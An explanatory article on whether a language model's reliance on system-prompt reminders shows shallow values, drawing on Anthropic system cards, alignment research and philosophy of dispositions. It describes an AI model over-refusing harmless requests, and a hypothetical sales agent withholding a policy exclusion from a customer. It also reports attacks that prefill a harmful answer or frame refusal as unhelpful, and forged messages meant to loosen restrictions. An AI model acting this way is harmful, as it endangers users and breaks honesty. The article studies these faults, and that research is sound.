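# Does safety behaviour that depends on reminders show that a language model's values are shallow?

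## How prompts and training each make a model behave safely

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude run on these models. What an assistant writes depends on its training and on the text available to it during a conversation, which usually includes instructions on how to behave. Some assistants behave safely with those instructions but less safely without them, and people disagree about what this implies about the values, if any, that the model learned in training.

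Before the release of Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that it tended to agree when a person said that hurting themselves helped them cope. Its replies discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support, but they also acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which Anthropic considers undesirable in any context. The company then added language to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places at the start of a conversation. A sentence in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) fits that description. It prohibits telling a person that self-harm "works, helps, or does something for them", even if the person made the claim first. With this sentence added, the same model makes the concession in fewer of its replies to the same message, but it still makes it in some. Anthropic's *System Card*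 (2026), a long report on its tests of the model before release, describes the fault as "partially mitigated" by the change.

### Weights and context

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that turns text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. Whatever else affects a reply arrives as input that the model reads, and all the text it can read when it writes its next words is its context. The chance of a particular reply is

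P(y | x, c; w)

where y is the reply, x the request, c the rest of the context (the system prompt, earlier messages, any documents) and w the weights. Because the model writes y in pieces, this is really a product of many smaller probabilities:

P(y | x, c; w) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, c; w)

A model uses what it has already written as context for what it writes next, so a reply that starts with a concession is more likely to go on conceding.

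Training changes the model's weights, w, which affects every conversation until the model is trained again, while a prompt changes the context, c, for one conversation. But a safety sentence in c has an effect only because training shaped w so that the model acts on such sentences. We also can't observe the effect of w on its own, because even an empty system prompt is one value of c.

What a tester can do is hold w fixed and vary c. Call any text in the context that restates how the model should behave a reminder, r. The reminder effect is the rate of safe behaviour with the reminder minus the rate without it, on the same tasks:

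P(safe | x, c + r; w) − P(safe | x, c; w), averaged over the requests x

Anthropic published figures of roughly this kind for Fable 5.1. It tested the model with no system prompt through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and with the default system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer website.

| Test | No system prompt | claude.ai | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
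| Single harmful requests, all policy areas: harmless replies | 94.67% | 99.53% | +4.9 |
| Single requests on suicide and self-harm: harmless replies | 99.30% | 100% | +0.7 |
| Whole conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) | +34 |
| Whole conversations on child safety: appropriate throughout | 84% (± 6) | 100% | +16 |
| Single benign requests: refused | 0% | 0.34% | +0.3 |

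The two columns differ by the whole prompt, which runs to several thousand words, so none of these numbers measures the effect of a single sentence. As the last row shows, the model with the prompt also turns down a few requests it should have answered. A prompt can also fail to help. In Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, handled 92% of the child-safety conversations appropriately without a system prompt and 85% on claude.ai.

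### What each stage of training can teach

Developers train an assistant in stages, all of which change the weights w. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually followed more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in the manner the text suggests. If a conversation opens with a careful or careless counsellor, the model will continue the counselling in the same manner. A base model can therefore write safe replies and has much of the knowledge they require, but it has no settled tendency to write them, so its safe behaviour depends almost entirely on the context.

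In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests and good replies, written by people or other models, and trains the model to predict the replies. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. This gives the model a default character and way of answering, so it responds to a bare question as an assistant, where a base model might have continued with five more questions. Fine-tuning works best on requests that resemble the examples. An example shows what a good reply looks like but doesn't establish why it is good, so a model can reproduce the tone of concern without the judgement behind it.

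Some training examples typically begin with a system prompt, followed by a reply that obeys it. These teach the model to follow instructions in its system prompt, so training deliberately puts sensitivity to reminders into the weights. A model that ignored its system prompt would be a worse product and, in many settings, less safe.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of copying example answers. A person or a program scores the replies, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. In symbols, training raises the average of a score r(x, c, y) over replies drawn from P(y | x, c; w). The score may come from people choosing the better of two answers (Anthropic pays crowd workers for "preference selection"), from another model that applies written principles, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Reinforcement learning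 can teach things that examples teach badly, such as how to recover from the model's own mistakes late in a conversation. Two of its limits come up often in this debate. First, the score usually depends on what the model wrote and reveals little about what led to it. Second, training gives feedback only in the contexts the developer included. If nearly every training conversation carried a safety prompt, a high average score would be compatible with almost any behaviour when the prompt is missing.

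Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, mostly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it aims to use post-training to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, a document describing how the company wants the model to think and act.

### Reminders in a deployed product

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its consumer apps since August 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes*. These prompts appear at the start of every conversation on claude.ai and in the apps. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, they provide current information and encourage certain behaviours, and updates to them do not apply to the API. A company that builds on the API has to write its own system prompt.

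Only part of the prompt for Fable 5.1 has to do with values. It contains product names, a rule against using bullet points when declining a task, and detailed rules on child safety, weapons, drugs and mental health. It also contains a long passage against reproducing song lyrics. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) doubted it was a coincidence that this passage appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Some lines correct facts. The prompt directs people with eating disorders to one American helpline because another, NEDA, has closed, and Anthropic warned in June that the model without the prompt might still name the closed one. It would be odd to conclude from this mistake that the model cares less about the person asking, since the mistake comes from old information.

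Reminders can also arrive in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six kinds of reminder or warning that the company may send when a classifier (a separate program that flags certain content) fires or some other condition is met. One of them, "long_conversation_reminder", is attached to the end of the person's message, and its stated purpose is to help Claude keep its instructions over long conversations. In the prompts for its 2025 models, Anthropic wrote that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations". The published prompts give the names of these reminders but not their wording. Anthropic promises in them that no such message will ever loosen Claude's restrictions. It also warns that users can forge these messages, so text that claims to come from Anthropic but would loosen the restrictions deserves suspicion.

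Outsiders cannot see all the instructions in a deployed model's context. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off, and keeps the other versions private. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, he received a set of rules that are not in the published prompt. According to the model's reply, they came from extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic has said about unpublished versions.

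The two system cards also show a behaviour moving from the prompt towards the weights. In June, reviewers found that Fable 5's underlying model often suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute. Anthropic added a rule to the prompt, and the suggestions became less frequent on claude.ai. By September the next model made them less often even with no prompt, and the rule, still in place, reinforced the improvement. The habit of granting that self-harm works went differently. In June the company found it "less responsive to system prompt steering" and named training as a possible remedy. In September it was still there, and it got the new sentence quoted at the start. Sometimes, then, a line in a system prompt marks a fault that the developer has noticed and not yet trained away. (Developers can also train a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one, a method known as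 context distillation.)

### Three meanings of "internalized"

People often frame this question as whether a model has internalized a value. In its plainest sense, "internalized" means that training has built the behaviour into the weights, so the model shows it without a reminder and in situations unlike the training data. In arguments about reminders, people use the word for at least three different claims.

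The weakest claim is that the behaviour is present without a reminder. It is the easiest to test, by removing the system prompt and counting how often the behaviour still occurs. Anthropic says it evaluates conversations about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model itself. On single requests about self-harm, Fable 5.1 passes comfortably, at 99.30%.

A stronger claim is that the behaviour is stable under pressure from a long conversation, a persuasive user or a large amount of text pointing the other way. The same model does much worse by this standard, dropping from 99.30% to 60%. Part of the drop occurs because one bad reply fails a whole conversation, but if each of ten replies independently passed 99.3% of the time, about 93% of conversations would still pass. The rest of the gap could come from harder material, stricter grading or a real weakening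 as the conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers did see some weakening in their longer tests, where the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn".

The strongest claim is that the model holds the value for the right reasons. Two models could give identical replies on every test, one because the request would hurt somebody and the other because its wording resembles requests that training penalized. Counting safe replies on familiar tests cannot distinguish them, because they would differ only on cases that nobody had tried. Finding the right reason in the model's output is not enough either. In one of the June tests, a user asked for the warning signs of grooming. The model recognized that the answer could be misused, but Anthropic found that this recognition changed only the framing of the reply, adding warnings and caveats, and left the substance as specific as before.

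### The inference

The argument at issue is short: *it needs reminding, so it does not hold the value.* Written out, it has two premises.

1. The model behaves safely with a reminder and markedly less safely without one.
2. A model that held the value would behave safely without the reminder.

The argument that a model lacks a value if it needs reminders has two premises. The first is that the model does not reliably behave safely without a reminder. The second is that it would do so if it held the value. The conclusion follows if both are true. The first can be measured and is plainly true for some models in some kinds of conversation, so the dispute is mostly about the second. The second is most plausible if "would behave safely" means "would nearly always do so" and "held the value" means little more than "behaves safely unprompted", but then the conclusion only repeats the measurement.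 People who make this argument generally want to claim something about how stable the model's behaviour is or the reasons behind it, and removing a reminder tests those only indirectly. "Does not hold the value" is also a crude description of a model that responds well in 60% of difficult conversations with no prompt, since it has evidently learned something from training.

There are three main views on what it means when a model's safe behaviour depends on reminders. One is that the model's values are shallow, a habit that lasts only while the context supports it. Another is that the values can still be firmly held, because people with sincere values also act on them more reliably when something brings those values to mind. The most radical view is that a model has no values apart from the role it is currently playing, so there are no underlying values for a reminder to reveal or replace.

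## The case that needing a reminder shows shallow values

The argument that reminders expose shallow values gets stronger when it comes with an account of what training did to the model. In full it runs roughly like this:

1. A value that an agent holds guides its actions without anybody having to mention it, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.
2. Some language models behave safely with a reminder in the context, and markedly less safely when the reminder is missing, far back or outweighed by other text.
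3. The drop does not come from missing information or a harder task.
4. The best explanation is that training left a thin habit, a tendency to write safe replies when certain cues are present.
5. So the model does not hold the value.

Premise 3 excludes cases like the closed helpline, where the prompt supplied a fact. Most of the published evidence bears on premise 4. Researchers have studied how much post-training changes a model, which situations the change covers and where in a reply it appears. Most of them were not studying reminders, so applying their results to reminders requires a further inference.

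### How little post-training may teach

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with people. ("Alignment" here means all post-training, not only safety training.) To test this, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 selected prompts and replies, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

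Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed a full or partial refusal of a harmful request, with an explanation. The model replied safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive test prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

If the hypothesis is right, a base model can already write careful replies, and post-training mostly selects them. A prompt can select them too, so a reminder and a thousand training examples would have a similar effect. A model whose training selected careful replies only weakly would then depend on the prompt to produce them.

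Later tests supported the hypothesis for style and safety more than for reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), gains in style and format levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested safety more directly in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze all of a Llama 2 base model except its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next piece of text, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. At the smaller of the two model sizes, the original base model gave harmful replies to 66% of a set of harmful requests, while the chat version and the base model with the retrained layer gave none. On school maths problems, the retrained layer recovered only about half of the chat version's gain over the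 base model.

On this test, changing only the final layer, which picks words, could reproduce everything post-training had added to safety. That is good evidence for the shallow view of safety in particular. But a final layer can only use what the earlier layers pass to it. The altered model still answered maths questions instead of refusing everything, so the unchanged layers must already have carried some information about which requests were harmful. The change may have been small because pretraining had already taught the model most of what it needed.

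Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

C(T, δ | w) = the length of the shortest program that uses the weights w and scores at least δ on task T

The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without the model and a short one with it. The program can contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, and its length is measured in bits. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. The tasks tested were maths, translation and instruction following, so the figure does not transfer to safety. A short program also does not imply a fragile result, since a person can learn from one sentence that a colleague is allergic to nuts and remember it for life.

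### Habits that break when norms conflict

In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) makes a broader argument about which situations training covers. He starts from the three norms that developers commonly train for: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These can conflict, and many successful attacks on chat assistants work by making a refusal look like a failure to help.

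People face such conflicts too. Millière borrows W. D. Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty, which carries some weight, and what a person ought to do all things considered. A promise creates a prima facie duty, but the need to prevent a serious accident can override it. People can often stop and work out which duty should prevail. On Millière's account, training on human preferences doesn't give a model a comparable ability. It strengthens tendencies to answer certain kinds of prompt in certain ways, and when a request activates two conflicting tendencies, the model follows one or the other depending on how the request is worded.

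He calls the result shallow in two senses. First, training leaves the unwanted abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach. Second, and more important to him, the safe behaviour extends only to prompts resembling the ones in training, so developers keep patching new failures as they are discovered.

Millière sets four minimum requirements for genuine deliberation. A model must detect conflicts between norms, even in new contexts, judge how much each norm matters in that context, weigh them to resolve the conflict, and act on the result. The last requirement is the most relevant to this debate. When Millière tested DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the model sometimes wrote down a safety concern in its reasoning and then supplied the harmful content anyway.

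One objection is that people fall for manipulation too. Millière agrees, but says that this happens mostly when hurry, stress or distraction stops them from deliberating, and that well-trained officials resist it remarkably well. His claim that people are "far more resilient" than models is plausible, but he bases it on research on moral psychology and social engineering (tricking people into breaking security rules) that did not put people and models through the same tests.

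Millière's account predicts reminder effects. A reminder makes harmlessness more prominent in the context. If the model follows the most prominent norm, removing the reminder should weaken safe behaviour, and so should adding text that emphasises a conflicting norm. But Millière defines alignment purely by behaviour, expressly to avoid taking a position on what it would mean for a model to have moral values. He concludes that the dispositions are shallow, and inferring that the values are shallow too requires premise 1.

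His examples are also from early 2025. He already saw promise in training models to reason about written safety rules, but noted that OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way, still failed against 28% of the strongest attacks on one benchmark.

### How far into a reply safety training reaches

The most cited evidence for shallowness comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper compared the base and chat versions of two small models, Llama 2 and Gemma, to find the positions in a reply where post-training had changed the token probabilities.

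They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer that another model had written. Both versions read the same request and the same answer up to a given point, and the researchers compared what each would write next. At position k the difference is

Dₖ = Σᵥ P(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁; w_chat) · log [ P(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁; w_chat) / P(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁; w_base) ]

where v runs over every possible next token. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero where the two versions agree exactly, and it grows as the chat version favours tokens that the base version considers unlikely.

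Suppose a base model would open with a refusal 10% of the time and its chat version 96% of the time. If we count only two outcomes, refusing or not, the divergence is 0.96 · ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 · ln(0.04/0.90), or about 2.05. If the two versions give identical probabilities fifty tokens later, the divergence there is 0. The measured curves had this general shape, high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

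A second experiment shows why changing the opening has such a large effect. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but when the experimenters made it start with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A refusal in ordinary text usually continues as a refusal, so the base model had already learned in pretraining how to continue one. When the experimenters instead supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

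The arithmetic of training allows this shortcut. Split the probability of a harmful answer h after its first token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can push the probability of a harmful reply to zero by pushing the probability of a harmful opening to zero, whatever the model would do after such an opening. The usual training data do little to change what it would do then. People who write example replies do not start to comply and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scores almost never correct what follows one.

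Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this into a theorem about learning. If the base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, a change in the weights can move the probabilities at that position at a rate of at most C√(2ε), for some constant C. Once a refusal is under way, ε is small, so training on later tokens changes the model little. In their measurements, the probability rose sharply after the opening but settled far short of certainty, so the theorem is an idealization. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) explains the same pattern differently, arguing that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction.

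Qi and colleagues inferred that several known weaknesses share this cause, and that safety training should reach further into the reply. As their main remedy, they fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, this training cut the rate of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%.

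Later fine-tuning can remove the safe behaviour, so they also designed a training method that protects the opening of the response. The method weakens the training signal on a token as its probability moves away from the chat model's, most strongly for the first five tokens.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The pattern Qi and colleagues found also appears in newer models. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on refusals in the standard way and then bypassed the refusal opening. The average rate of harmful replies rose by 58.6 percentage points to 65.1% in one model and by 39.5 points to 42.6% in the other. Training the models to take on a safe role made the rise much smaller in most cases.

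Developers can increase token depth through training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), training models to reason about safety kept their divergence from the base model high throughout replies to harmful requests and low in replies to general ones.

Deeper changes to a model do not always lead to fewer harmful replies, though. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse harmful requests, then traced the internal computation behind the refusals. Training on written reasons produced a distinct pattern in all three models, usually less concentrated in a few layers. But training on pairs of better and worse replies led to lower rates of harmful replies on most tests. After that training,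 Gemma also rejected 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 0.8% after training on reasons.

Supplying part of a model's reply is also a less clean test than it was in 2024. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, placed harmful actions in models' earlier turns, then asked the models whether they had written those turns. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said it had not. If a model stops harmful conduct that experimenters started in its name, it may be rejecting the conduct or only noticing that it did not write the text.

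### Recognition that outlasts refusal

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that models still register harm once a reply is under way, even though they often stop refusing. After 25 tokens of a supplied harmful answer, several models that had refused nearly every request refused fewer than one in ten. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. A Gemma model given the kind of recovery training Qi and colleagues used still refused only about half the time after 500 tokens, so the training had delayed the failure without preventing it.

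Chat software places a marker before each of the assistant's turns. The researchers then inserted this marker in the middle of a reply and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that point to separate harmful conversations from benign ones. Accuracy exceeded 99.5% across several families of models. The same kind of classifier did clearly worse on the state at the last word the model had written.

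Inserting the marker also changed what some models wrote. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The marker contains no statement about safety or how to behave, so it is not a reminder in the sense used here. It brought back the refusal just by returning the model to the point where a reply begins.

The best reply so far to the shallow view is that the model had the information that the text was harmful all along, but failed to turn it into a refusal. This does not refute the view, because a classifier that detects harm in a model's internal state shows that the information exists, but the model may not use it. In DeepSeek's model, the classifier worked almost perfectly while the inserted marker restored refusals less reliably. People, too, can know that something is harmful without caring about it. The restored refusals are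 better evidence of a lasting disposition, but they may come from the same trained opening, triggered a second time.

### Token depth and the depth of values

A model can be shallow in tokens without having shallow values, and the reverse is also possible. Training is shallow in tokens if it changed the probabilities at the start of a reply and left the later ones close to the base model's. When people call a model's values shallow, they are usually talking about the range of situations in which it acts well and its reasons for doing so.

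Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 so that it could refuse even forty tokens into a harmful answer. It learned this from 256 artificial texts that break off mid-thought and that the researchers call incoherent. None of the texts explained why the request was wrong. The model's safe behaviour then extended further into its replies, but there is no reason to think it got any better at weighing conflicting norms.

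In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) treated the first tokens a model writes as the best place for a decision. Before each reply, their model writes a short assessment of what the person wants and decides whether to comply or refuse. They trained it with reinforcement learning that rewards the right decision in the last turn of a conversation. Across five sets of conversations designed to draw out harmful content, the share of safe replies from a Llama 3.1 model rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. A system prompt asking for this format, without any training, accounted for about six points of that gain. In a Qwen model, the prompt alone raised the share from 46.1% to 71.8%, and training raised it further to 93.4%.

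Here training mostly affects a few tokens near the start, as we would expect if a model decides what to do before it answers. When the experimenters forced the decision to refuse, the reply was safe every time, even before training. But the models did not always decide well. Refusals of harmless requests that only sound dangerous rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in the Llama model and from 7.2% to 26.4% in the Qwen model, which suggests that the decision still depends partly on how a request sounds.

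Qi and colleagues' finding is still worrying despite the gap between tokens and values. Their curve followed harmful answers, and where the chat model agreed with the base model, it was about as likely to continue the harmful answer. But they compared two sets of weights in the same context, whereas a reminder effect is a difference between two contexts. Connecting the two would require evidence that reminders work mainly by changing how replies open. A natural check would be to compute Dₖ for one model with and without its reminder.

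For now, Millière's point about unfamiliar conflicts supports premise 4 better than token depth does, because his point concerns the situations in which safe behaviour fails. Premise 1 is harder to test on a model because it is a claim about what holding a value requires of any agent, including people, and people do not obviously meet that requirement.

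## The case that needing a reminder is normal for real values

A driver who cares about other people's safety may still slow down near a school only after seeing the sign, and people don't conclude from this that the driver was indifferent to hitting a child. Those who think real values can need reminders reason about language models in the same way. They accept that some models behave less safely without a reminder, but they reject the premise that an agent who held the value would not need one. They think that what the need for a reminder shows about a model's values depends on what the reminder contributed.

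### What a reminder can contribute

A reminder can serve at least four purposes. It can supply a fact, specify which of several acceptable behaviours someone wants, bring a known rule to attention, or supply a missing motive. Defenders say that only a missing motive is evidence that the value is shallow.

The line in Anthropic's system prompt about the closed helpline supplies a fact. In other cases, the model already has the facts, and several replies would be acceptable. A hospital may want a model to tell nurses the maximum dose of a drug immediately, while a helpline for teenagers may want the same model to refer such questions to a pharmacist. The model cannot tell from the question alone which reply the operator wants. Developers intend this dependence and train assistants to respond to legitimate instructions.

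The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* argues against relying too heavily on instructions. It contrasts compliance, which means following rules, with integrity, which the philosopher J. David Velleman describes as acting consistently with who one is. In its example, an AI agent negotiating a contract discovers that the other side has made a mistake in the agent's favour. No instruction forbids exploiting the mistake, so an agent that only follows rules may exploit it. An agent with integrity would not, whether or not anyone was watching. This is a good objection to a model guided only by its instructions. But an agent with integrity could still let the client decide what price to accept while refusing to profit from the error. We would want instructions to change a model's behaviour only within fixed limits.

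A reminder can also bring a known rule back to a model's attention. Suppose a developer tells a coding model at the start of a long session to keep customers' names out of the log files. Forty messages later, the model writes a line that logs them. When the developer asks it to check for personal data, it removes the names and correctly explains why they should not be there. The rule was still in the context but had stopped affecting what the model wrote.

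Now suppose a model sells insurance and has instructions to close as many sales as it can. It notes in its written reasoning that the policy excludes the customer's illness and that the customer would want to know, but it doesn't tell the customer. The operator then adds a sentence saying that honesty with customers will count in the model's evaluation, and the model starts to mention the exclusion. The model had already noted the exclusion and why it mattered to the customer, so the new sentence gave it a reason to act that the customer's interests had not.

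A one-sentence reminder can supply missing information, guide a choice between legitimate options, correct a lapse of attention, or do several of these at once. The measured effect of the reminder is a single number, so it doesn't separate these roles, though experimenters can partly separate them by changing what the reminder says. The argument for shallow values already excludes cases of missing information. Critics of the argument want it to exclude legitimate choices and lapses of attention too, which could leave much less of the effect to explain.

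However, attention and motive are not sharply separate, because part of caring about something is noticing when it is at stake. If a father forgets to collect his daughter from school once, people will assume he was distracted, but if he forgets every week unless somebody rings him, they will start to doubt how much he cares, even if he is always sorry.

### The glass in the packing

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, as fragile things tend to break when something hits them. The simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out along with its problems, is this:

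x is disposed to do M when C if and only if x would do M if C were the case.

If that were right, one clearly harmful answer to a harmful request would show that the model was not disposed to refuse that request in those conditions. But Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird pointed out that a fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, yet still seems fragile. The packing leaves the structure of the glass unchanged and only blocks the process that leads from the blow to the break. Johnston called this masking.

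A long conversation, or an instruction to pursue profit, might mask a safe disposition in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that a marker for a new turn brought back Claude Sonnet 4's refusals, which seems similar to taking the glass out of its packing so that it can break. Failure in one setting therefore does not prove that a model lacks the disposition.

The same literature also describes objects that seem to have a disposition they lack. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person nearby who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart on hearing it. The dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck because of that person. Philosophers call this kind of interference a mimicker. A classifier that detects a risky message and triggers a reminder could work similarly, producing safe replies even if the model has little disposition of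 its own to give them. The possibility of masking therefore means that unsafe replies without a reminder don't prove the model lacks a value, but it is not evidence that the model has one.

The comparison with a packed glass fits some failures better than others. Packing is added to the glass, whereas a missing reminder is an absence, so if a model fails on a bare request with nothing else in its context, it is hard to identify the mask. A defender could reply that some dispositions need a background condition, as a match needs oxygen to light, or that the mask might be inside the model, such as a trained habit of agreeing with the user that overrides its concern for the user.

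Philosophers disagree about whether an object keeps a disposition when something inside the object interferes with it. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the same microstructure as a fragile glass, plus an inner property that would destroy that microstructure if anything struck the object. Choi says the object is not fragile. Randolph Clarke, Lauren Ashwell and several others have criticised this view. The answer hardly matters for predicting what a model will do, because an inner habit is present wherever the model is used. It could matter for repair, since weakening a habit that competes with a value is a different task from building a value that was never there.

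Choi and Lars Gundersen reject even the ordinary example of the packed glass. They say the glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without the packing*. By the same reasoning, a model that needs its reminder is disposed to be safe with the reminder and not disposed to be safe without it. Both sides agree on what the glass would do and disagree only about how to describe it, and the same is true of some of the dispute about models.

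David Manley and Ryan Wasserman avoid the choice by making dispositions a matter of proportion. On their account an object has the disposition if it would act in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. Applied to a model with weights w, this gives something like

S(w) = Σ_c μ(c) · P(safe | x, c; w), averaged over the requests x

where μ(c) is the weight given to context c, and the weights add up to 1. Take Fable 5.1's results in whole conversations about suicide and self-harm, 94% appropriate with the claude.ai prompt and 60% with no prompt. If nine in ten conversations carried the prompt, S would be 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 60, or about 91%. If half did, it would be 77%.

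So a model can have more or less of the disposition, which seems right, but the amount depends on μ, the weights given to different contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes choosing such weights as extremely difficult for objects in general. For a deployed model, the obvious choice is to weight each context by how often it occurs in actual use. But this gives almost no weight to rare contexts, where some of the worst harms could occur.

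### Character and situation in people

In a 1972 experiment, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of a shopping plaza phone booth for some callers. As each caller came out, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who did not find one.

Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, uses this experiment to introduce situationism, the view that differences in behaviour often owe more to people's circumstances than to their characters. The two groups differed by more than 80 percentage points, far more than any difference in Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, although only 41 people took part. Doris doubts that people commonly have broad traits, such as compassion, that would show across very different situations. He thinks many of people's stable tendencies are "local"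 traits, tied to narrow kinds of situation, so that someone may reliably help after finding a dime and reliably not help otherwise.

Some recent findings about language models look like an extreme form of this. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and gave each of the 25 combinations a trust score, its measure of value alignment. The prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. But most of those prompts gave the model an outlook to adopt, whereas nobody told the callers in the plaza to be kind. The percentages also depend on the choice of prompts, since the model would presumably have accounted for more of the variation if the five prompts had been similar.

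The philosopher Gilbert Harman took the strongest position on people, writing in 1999 that there may be no ordinary character traits of the kind people believe in. He relied on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which most participants followed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks, and on a study in which people in a hurry were less likely to stop for someone who needed help. In *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), he took the milder position that social psychology undermines confidence that character traits obviously exist, but does not demonstrate that there are none. He would rather put effort into arranging institutions to keep people out of situations where they act badly than into building character. The equivalent for a language model would be to make sure the system prompt is always there.

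Athanassoulis argues in *A Response to Harman* that the experiments show something less surprising, that full virtue is rare. Aristotle distinguished a virtuous person, who does the right thing without inner conflict, from a continent person, who does it after overcoming a contrary desire, and an incontinent person, who knows what is right but gives in. Most people are continent or incontinent, and move between the two as the pressure changes. A usually kind person who hurries past a stranger when late for a lecture lacks full virtue, but their usual kindness is still real. Athanassoulis also notes that we cannot tell virtue from continence by watching what people do, because both produce the same act.

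The disagreement about models depends partly on what "holding a value" means. If it means having the value as a fully virtuous person would, then someone who holds it needs no reminder, and a model with a large reminder effect does not hold it. Most people do not hold it in that sense either. If ordinary decent people count as holding the value, then someone can hold it and still need reminders. Anyone who claims that people have real values and reminder-dependent models do not must therefore point to some other difference between them. One candidate is that people fail mainly under pressure, while a model may fail merely because a paragraph is missing.

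Defenders reply that nobody tests a person with an empty context. People remember being caught and forgiven, and they have colleagues around them and laws to follow. A model with no system prompt has only its weights and the request. How much this reply helps the defenders' case depends on what the weights already contain, since training could in principle have put there much of what a person remembers.

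### The Ten Commandments experiment

The human comparison would be stronger if there were good evidence that reminders make people more honest. For ten years a famous experiment seemed to show that they do. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked 229 people to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. The participants then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. Two participants, chosen at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Half tore out the page of grids and reported only a total, so they could exaggerate without being caught.

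| 2008 experiment | Could cheat | Could not cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled ten books | 4.22 grids | 3.06 grids |
| Recalled the Ten Commandments | 2.77 grids | 3.12 grids |

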